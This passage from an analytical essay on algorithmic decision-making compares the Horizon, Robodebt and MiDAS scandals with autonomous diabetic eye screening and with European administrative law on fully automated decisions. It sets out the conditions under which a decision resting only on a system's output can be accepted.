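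Bringing back section 69 might not have saved many of the defendants. In several prosecutions a Fujitsu employee stated that, to the best of her knowledge, the system had been operating properly at all material times, which closely follows the wording of the old rule. Harjinder Butoy received the full keystroke data, but his experts struggled to understand the system, and the jury heard as an agreed fact that Horizon had been working properly. He needed the error lists and somebody able to test his branch's data against them. A duty to disclose known faults and check whether any could have produced the disputed figure would have helped him more than a general certificate that the system was working.

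### Making the accused disprove the output

Robodebt, MiDAS and Horizon did not use machine learning. Robodebt's central error was an arithmetic division, MiDAS matched wage records against claims, and Horizon was accounting software. The 93% reversal rate in Michigan therefore can't be used to estimate how often a trained risk model or a face search would be wrong. The systems' designers could also have traced the errors to a false assumption or a faulty line of code, whereas a trained model's mistakes may have no such identifiable cause.

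The Post Office and the Australian department treated the output in similar ways. The Court of Appeal held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating Horizon's figure as a certain loss and leaving the accused to show that no loss had occurred. Amato was in a similar position when the department added a penalty because it hadn't heard from her. An innocent person may be unable to provide the proof required. The Australian debts could concern fortnights five years earlier, for which a casual worker may no longer have payslips.

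Silence in response to an accusation is weak evidence of guilt. Suppose 80% of people who owe money don't reply to a letter, and neither do 60% of those who owe nothing, because they have moved, don't understand it or have lost their records. Silence then multiplies the odds of a debt by only 1.3, raising a probability of 50% to 57%. The people in the 62,000 cases in Michigan's final review had not appealed, yet the state reversed 70% of the findings. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor had found the agency's notices inadequate, so people could not appeal in time.

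Unchallenged findings can make a system look reliable. In January 2012 the Post Office's board heard that the business had won every criminal prosecution in which it had used evidence based on Horizon's integrity. The courts had relied on Horizon's data and on the Post Office's assurances about it, so the convictions did not independently confirm that the system was reliable. In 2010 a senior manager had considered an independent review and warned that any sign of doubt about Horizon would halt all the prosecutions.

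Machine learning could carry the same mistake directly into the next system. Developers need past examples of fraud to train a model to predict it, and an agency's unappealed findings are an obvious source. If Michigan had trained a model on its 62,000 findings before the review, about seven in ten of the examples labelled as fraud would have been findings that the state later withdrew. A test against the same records would have counted the model as accurate whenever it reproduced those findings.

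## Where decisions on algorithmic evidence alone are accepted

Regulators, doctors and courts accept some decisions that rest on an algorithm's output alone. The most developed example is screening for diabetic eye disease, which Holm was reluctant to let his Merit Argument rule out. Real screening services now work much as he imagined, so there is evidence on how well they perform.

### Eye screening without a clinician

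The FDA authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, in April 2018. Staff at an ordinary clinic take two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks that the photographs are clear enough, and others look for signs of damage, such as bleeding and fatty deposits. The system combines their findings into one of two results. The patient either has more than mild disease and needs to see a specialist, or can come back in a year. No clinician looks at the photographs before the system gives its result. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that the word "autonomous" covers only this step, since the specialist still makes the final diagnosis. The manufacturer, not the clinician, accepts liability by contract, which is unusual.

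Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, report the trial behind the authorisation. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care sites, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours' training. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures and scans of the retina's thickness, which a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded to provide the reference standard. The developers froze the software before the trial began.

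Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software found 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, against goals of 85% and 82.5%. The lower bound of the confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8%, so the true figure could be below the 85% goal. IDx, the company that made the system, is one of the institutions behind the paper.

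The software cleared 581 people, of whom 25 (4%) had the disease. It caught all 16 people at the most advanced stage. Thickness scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people, and the software missed 3 of them. The experts in Wisconsin could identify this swelling from photographs in only 6 of the 19, so a clinician who checked the software by looking at photographs would probably not have caught these misses.

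### Performance in use

Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the same system on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. Only 63% got a result. For the rest, either staff could not take usable photographs or the software rejected the ones they took. The study did not allow staff to retake rejected photographs or to widen patients' pupils with eye drops, which nearly a quarter of the American participants had needed. Patients without a result were on average about 15 years older than those with one. The software also rejected the photographs of about 60% of the few patients whose cataracts obscured the retina. When the software gave a result, it overstated the severity in 41% of cases and understated it in 5%, compared with an ophthalmologist's examination. Some overstatements would not matter in practice,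 because a patient graded as mild instead of healthy would still not need a referral.

The largest deployment with published results is in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where a system from Google and its sister company Verily has screened over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy. American ophthalmologists regraded a random sample of 4,537 images for *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025). The system had referred all 146 patients with severe or more advanced disease and missed 3.7% of a wider group with sight-threatening disease. The study kept only images on which three graders agreed, which probably left out some of the hardest ones. At many sites an ophthalmologist also reviewed the patient, and only the diabetes clinics relied on the software alone. Several of the researchers work at Google.

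In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues tested eight systems, in which they had no commercial interest, on stored images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. They had invited 25 manufacturers, and neither the maker of IDx-DR nor Google took part. The systems detected between 95.8% and 99.5% of the most advanced cases. In a separate set of such cases, the human graders who look at the images first had detected 96.4%.

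*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports much worse results from a public clinic in Moga, India, where the software missed about a fifth of the eyes that needed referral and roughly three quarters of those with swelling at the centre of the retina.

| Study | Disease found | Healthy or mild cases wrongly flagged | No usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
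| Abràmoff and colleagues, American trial | 87% | 9% | 4% |
| Brant and colleagues, Tamil Nadu | 96% | 5% | 21% |
| Rudnicka and colleagues, eight systems in London | 84% to 99% | 4% to 61% | Counted as flagged |
| *Real-World Evaluation*, Moga | 79% | 2% | 0.5% |

The studies define disease differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the last column shows a difference in how readily eyes were rejected as ungradable. Human graders in Moga considered 50 eyes impossible to grade, and the software rejected only 4 of these. Rejecting few eyes makes a system look efficient, but its results may be unreliable for the patients who most need an examination.

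### The case for leaving the clinician out

The best argument for automatic screening is that many patients would otherwise get no screening. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. Suppose that 240 of 1,000 diabetic patients have eye disease, and that half of the 1,000 would see a specialist for a routine examination. Specialists who never made a mistake would find 120 cases in 500 appointments. If software with the trial's accuracy screened everyone at their usual clinic instead, it would flag about 209 of the patients with eye disease and 71 of the others. If half of those flagged saw a specialist, the specialists would find about 105 cases in 140 appointments. If 60% did, they would find about 125 in 168. The software therefore leads to far more cases found per appointment, but to more cases overall only if enough of the flagged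 patients see a specialist.

Faster results can improve attendance at referral appointments. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a randomised trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of referred patients went to their appointment if they heard the software's result at once, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader. Screening at an ordinary clinic can also be cheaper. Atta (2026), in *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, reports savings of about 52% per diagnosed case, mostly because patients and their carers lost less time and money.

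Software can also treat like cases alike. Among the fifteen most active judges in one American disability-benefits office, the share of claims granted ranged from under 10% to over 90%. Unless those judges received very different claims, the outcome depended heavily on who heard the case. Software applies one threshold to everybody, but it can still make more mistakes about some groups than others. In London, one system's false positive rate differed by 44 percentage points between groups of patients.

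Adding a person can also make the results worse, as earlier experiments on decision aids found. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* reports on a service in which general practitioners could overrule the software. An ophthalmologist reviewed 328 cases that the software had marked for referral and the doctor had graded as mild, and agreed with the software in 306 of them. The doctors also referred 180 patients whom the software would have cleared. Of these, 150 had no sign of the disease, and graders recorded moderate or severe disease in only three. The researchers chose the 328 cases because they were difficult, so the figures don't measure how often the doctors were wrong overall. But the doctors were mostly looking at the same photographs as the software, so they had little new evidence to justify an override.

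Health authorities have still been slow to adopt these systems. Scotland has used an older, rule-based program since 2011. AOP's *UK National Screening Committee consults on use of AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the committee still did not recommend automated grading, but asked for views on new evidence that some systems are as effective as human graders. The consultation ran until 3 August, and the committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) said the committee would consider the responses before updating its recommendation. Rudnicka and her colleagues tested a limited proposal, in which software alone would clear the low-risk images and people would grade the rest.

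### What follows each result

A high rate of false alarms is tolerable in eye screening because a positive result leads to an examination, and nobody is treated on the output alone. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, a study from October 2026, software flagged 271 of 1,051 patients, but only 25 of those flagged needed a referral. The other 246 needed another appointment, but they would have had unnecessary laser treatment if a flag had led straight to it.

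However, the examination happens only if the patient attends. Nearly half of the Rwandan patients did not, even with an immediate result. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites an American study in which 35.5% of patients attended within three months when software assisted the graders, compared with 12% without it.

A negative result usually means no further checks until the next screening. Holm's objection therefore applies mainly to the people the software clears, the same group that the London proposal would leave to software. Under human grading in north-east London, a second person checks only a tenth of the cases in which the first grader sees no disease, so one person's reading of the photographs already decides the other nine tenths. Replacing that person with equally accurate software would not change the amount of evidence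 behind each decision.

Patients may also think a negative result rules out more than it does. The American software tests only for diabetic eye disease, and six people in the trial whom it did not flag had a feature that can indicate glaucoma. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of them had glaucoma. A specialist examining the eye might have noticed, but a patient told only that the screening found nothing may skip other eye examinations.

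Utah began automating prescription renewals in a 2026 pilot. Unlike a positive screening result, which leads to an examination, an approved renewal gives the patient a drug. That drug may no longer be suitable if the patient has a new side effect or takes another medicine, so a mistaken renewal could cause harm before anyone looks for further evidence.

### Fixed rules and discretion

Administrative law accepts full automation for a different reason. In *Case 1*, part of a comparison by lawyers from several countries, Zußner and Wang (2026) consider a restaurant owner who applies online for a €5,000 pandemic bonus. The website blocks her application and tells her she is not eligible, without saying why.

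In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if the authority has no discretion over what to do once the facts are clear and no margin of appreciation, which is latitude in judging whether an open-ended legal term applies. Legislators did not trust software to weigh competing considerations or interpret ambiguous terms, so they limited automation to cases in which the facts lead to a single lawful result. Software may decide who gets a bonus for restaurants whose takings fell by at least 30%, but an official has to decide if the bonus is for owners in "serious hardship" and the authority must judge what that means.

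As with the Italian teachers' points, the result of such a rule is correct if the owner's accounts are accurate and the programmers translated the rule correctly into code. A retinal score can be wrong even if the software works as intended.

A decision that involves no discretion can still rest on poor evidence. Australia's benefit rules prescribed what people should receive for a given fortnightly income, but the robodebt scheme lacked data on fortnightly incomes. Similarly, if a legislature required an investigation of every family with a risk score above 18, the law would allow only one result for each such family, but the score would still be only a prediction.

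Estonia has provided nearly all its public services online for about twenty years, and it too rules out automated decisions where officials have discretion. Opponents of tree felling claimed in court that the forestry authority had let AI decide on permits. In December 2022 the Tallinn Administrative Court found that the authority had used other electronic tools, which left its staff free to decide. It added that an authority remains responsible for a decision even if a computer proposed it.

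In 2023, the same court ruled on the allocation of pupils to schools by an algorithm. In *Case 3* (2026), another part of the same comparison, Katrin Nyman-Metcalf describes the complaint that the algorithm had served the schools' interests, such as spreading pupils evenly, rather than the children's. The court held that if an authority sets the task wrongly, the result is also wrong and the authority must correct it. Checking the calculation would not have revealed such a mistake.

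### Evidence that arrives only on appeal

Many automated systems use other evidence only if the person contests the result. A German court that hears the restaurant owner's case examines the facts for itself and can award the bonus directly. She may have had no chance to explain before then, because German courts don't require an authority to hear applicants before refusing them. Most legal scholars think the authority should have to.

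Deciding cases automatically and reviewing them on appeal can save a great deal of work. Software handles the clear cases, and officials spend their time on people who have something to add. But this depends on those people coming forward. Suppose an agency automatically refuses 100,000 applications, 2,000 of them wrongly. If one in ten of the wrongly refused applicants appeals and they all win, 1,800 mistakes remain. An agency that counted only successful appeals would put its error rate at 0.2% instead of 2%. A random check of 1,000 refusals, appealed or not, would find about 20 mistakes and reveal the true rate. A lack of appeals can be misleading in practice too. Michigan reversed 70% of the fraud findings that people had not appealed.

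An applicant may not even have a decision to appeal. In the Netherlands, a man could not complete an online form for pandemic support because, according to a message on the website, his housing costs were too low. The authority argued that this message was not a formal decision. In 2022 an Amsterdam court disagreed and let him challenge it based on a screenshot. To make challenges easier, French law requires authorities to tell people when a decision rests on an algorithm, and a fully automated decision without this notice is void. Authorities must also be able to explain the algorithm, so if nobody can explain a model, they may use it only to support a human decision.

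Other rules require someone to check before a decision does any harm. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union required a person to re-examine each case before an authority takes a measure against anyone. Chinese law bars agencies from imposing penalties based on camera recordings they have not reviewed. These checks protect people who would never appeal, but they remove some of the speed that made automation attractive.

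### Conditions for acceptance

The accepted cases suggest four conditions, though none is enough by itself.

The output must be accurate for the people and place where the agency uses it. A good trial elsewhere would not have helped the patients in Moga, whose software missed most of the central swelling. The evaluation must also include people who get no result, who made up more than a third of the patients in Germany. Proven accuracy is not enough on its own, since most people would not convict Hank on the prison yard headcount even though it is right about 99 prisoners in 100.

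Someone must also be able to check whether the output was right. An ophthalmologist can examine a patient's eye, and an official can add up a teacher's points again, but nobody can check whether a man in prison would have reoffended if free. Robodebt also concerned a checkable fact, since payslips could have shown what people earned each fortnight. Such facts protect people only if somebody checks them in enough cases.

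A false alarm in eye screening leads to an unnecessary appointment, which is mild compared with a night in a cell after a false face match. A missed case is more serious. According to Brant and colleagues, half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease, the most advanced stage, go blind within five years. Waiting a year is acceptable mainly because the better systems rarely miss advanced disease, so most patients they wrongly clear still have time. If a patient never returns, the harm may be irreversible. In Hannah's case, a missed call could leave her in danger with no later check arranged, so the county could not use eye screening to defend its decision.

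Finally, people need a usable way to challenge the result. Eye screening does poorly on this condition. Harry has no reason to dispute a result that clears him, just as Hannah cannot contest a decision she has never heard of. A right of appeal is therefore almost useless for finding patients who were wrongly cleared, and the service has to look for these mistakes itself. The north-east London programme does this for human graders by rechecking a random tenth of the clear results. If software takes over the first reading, the programme could keep this check and use it to measure how many patients the software wrongly clears.
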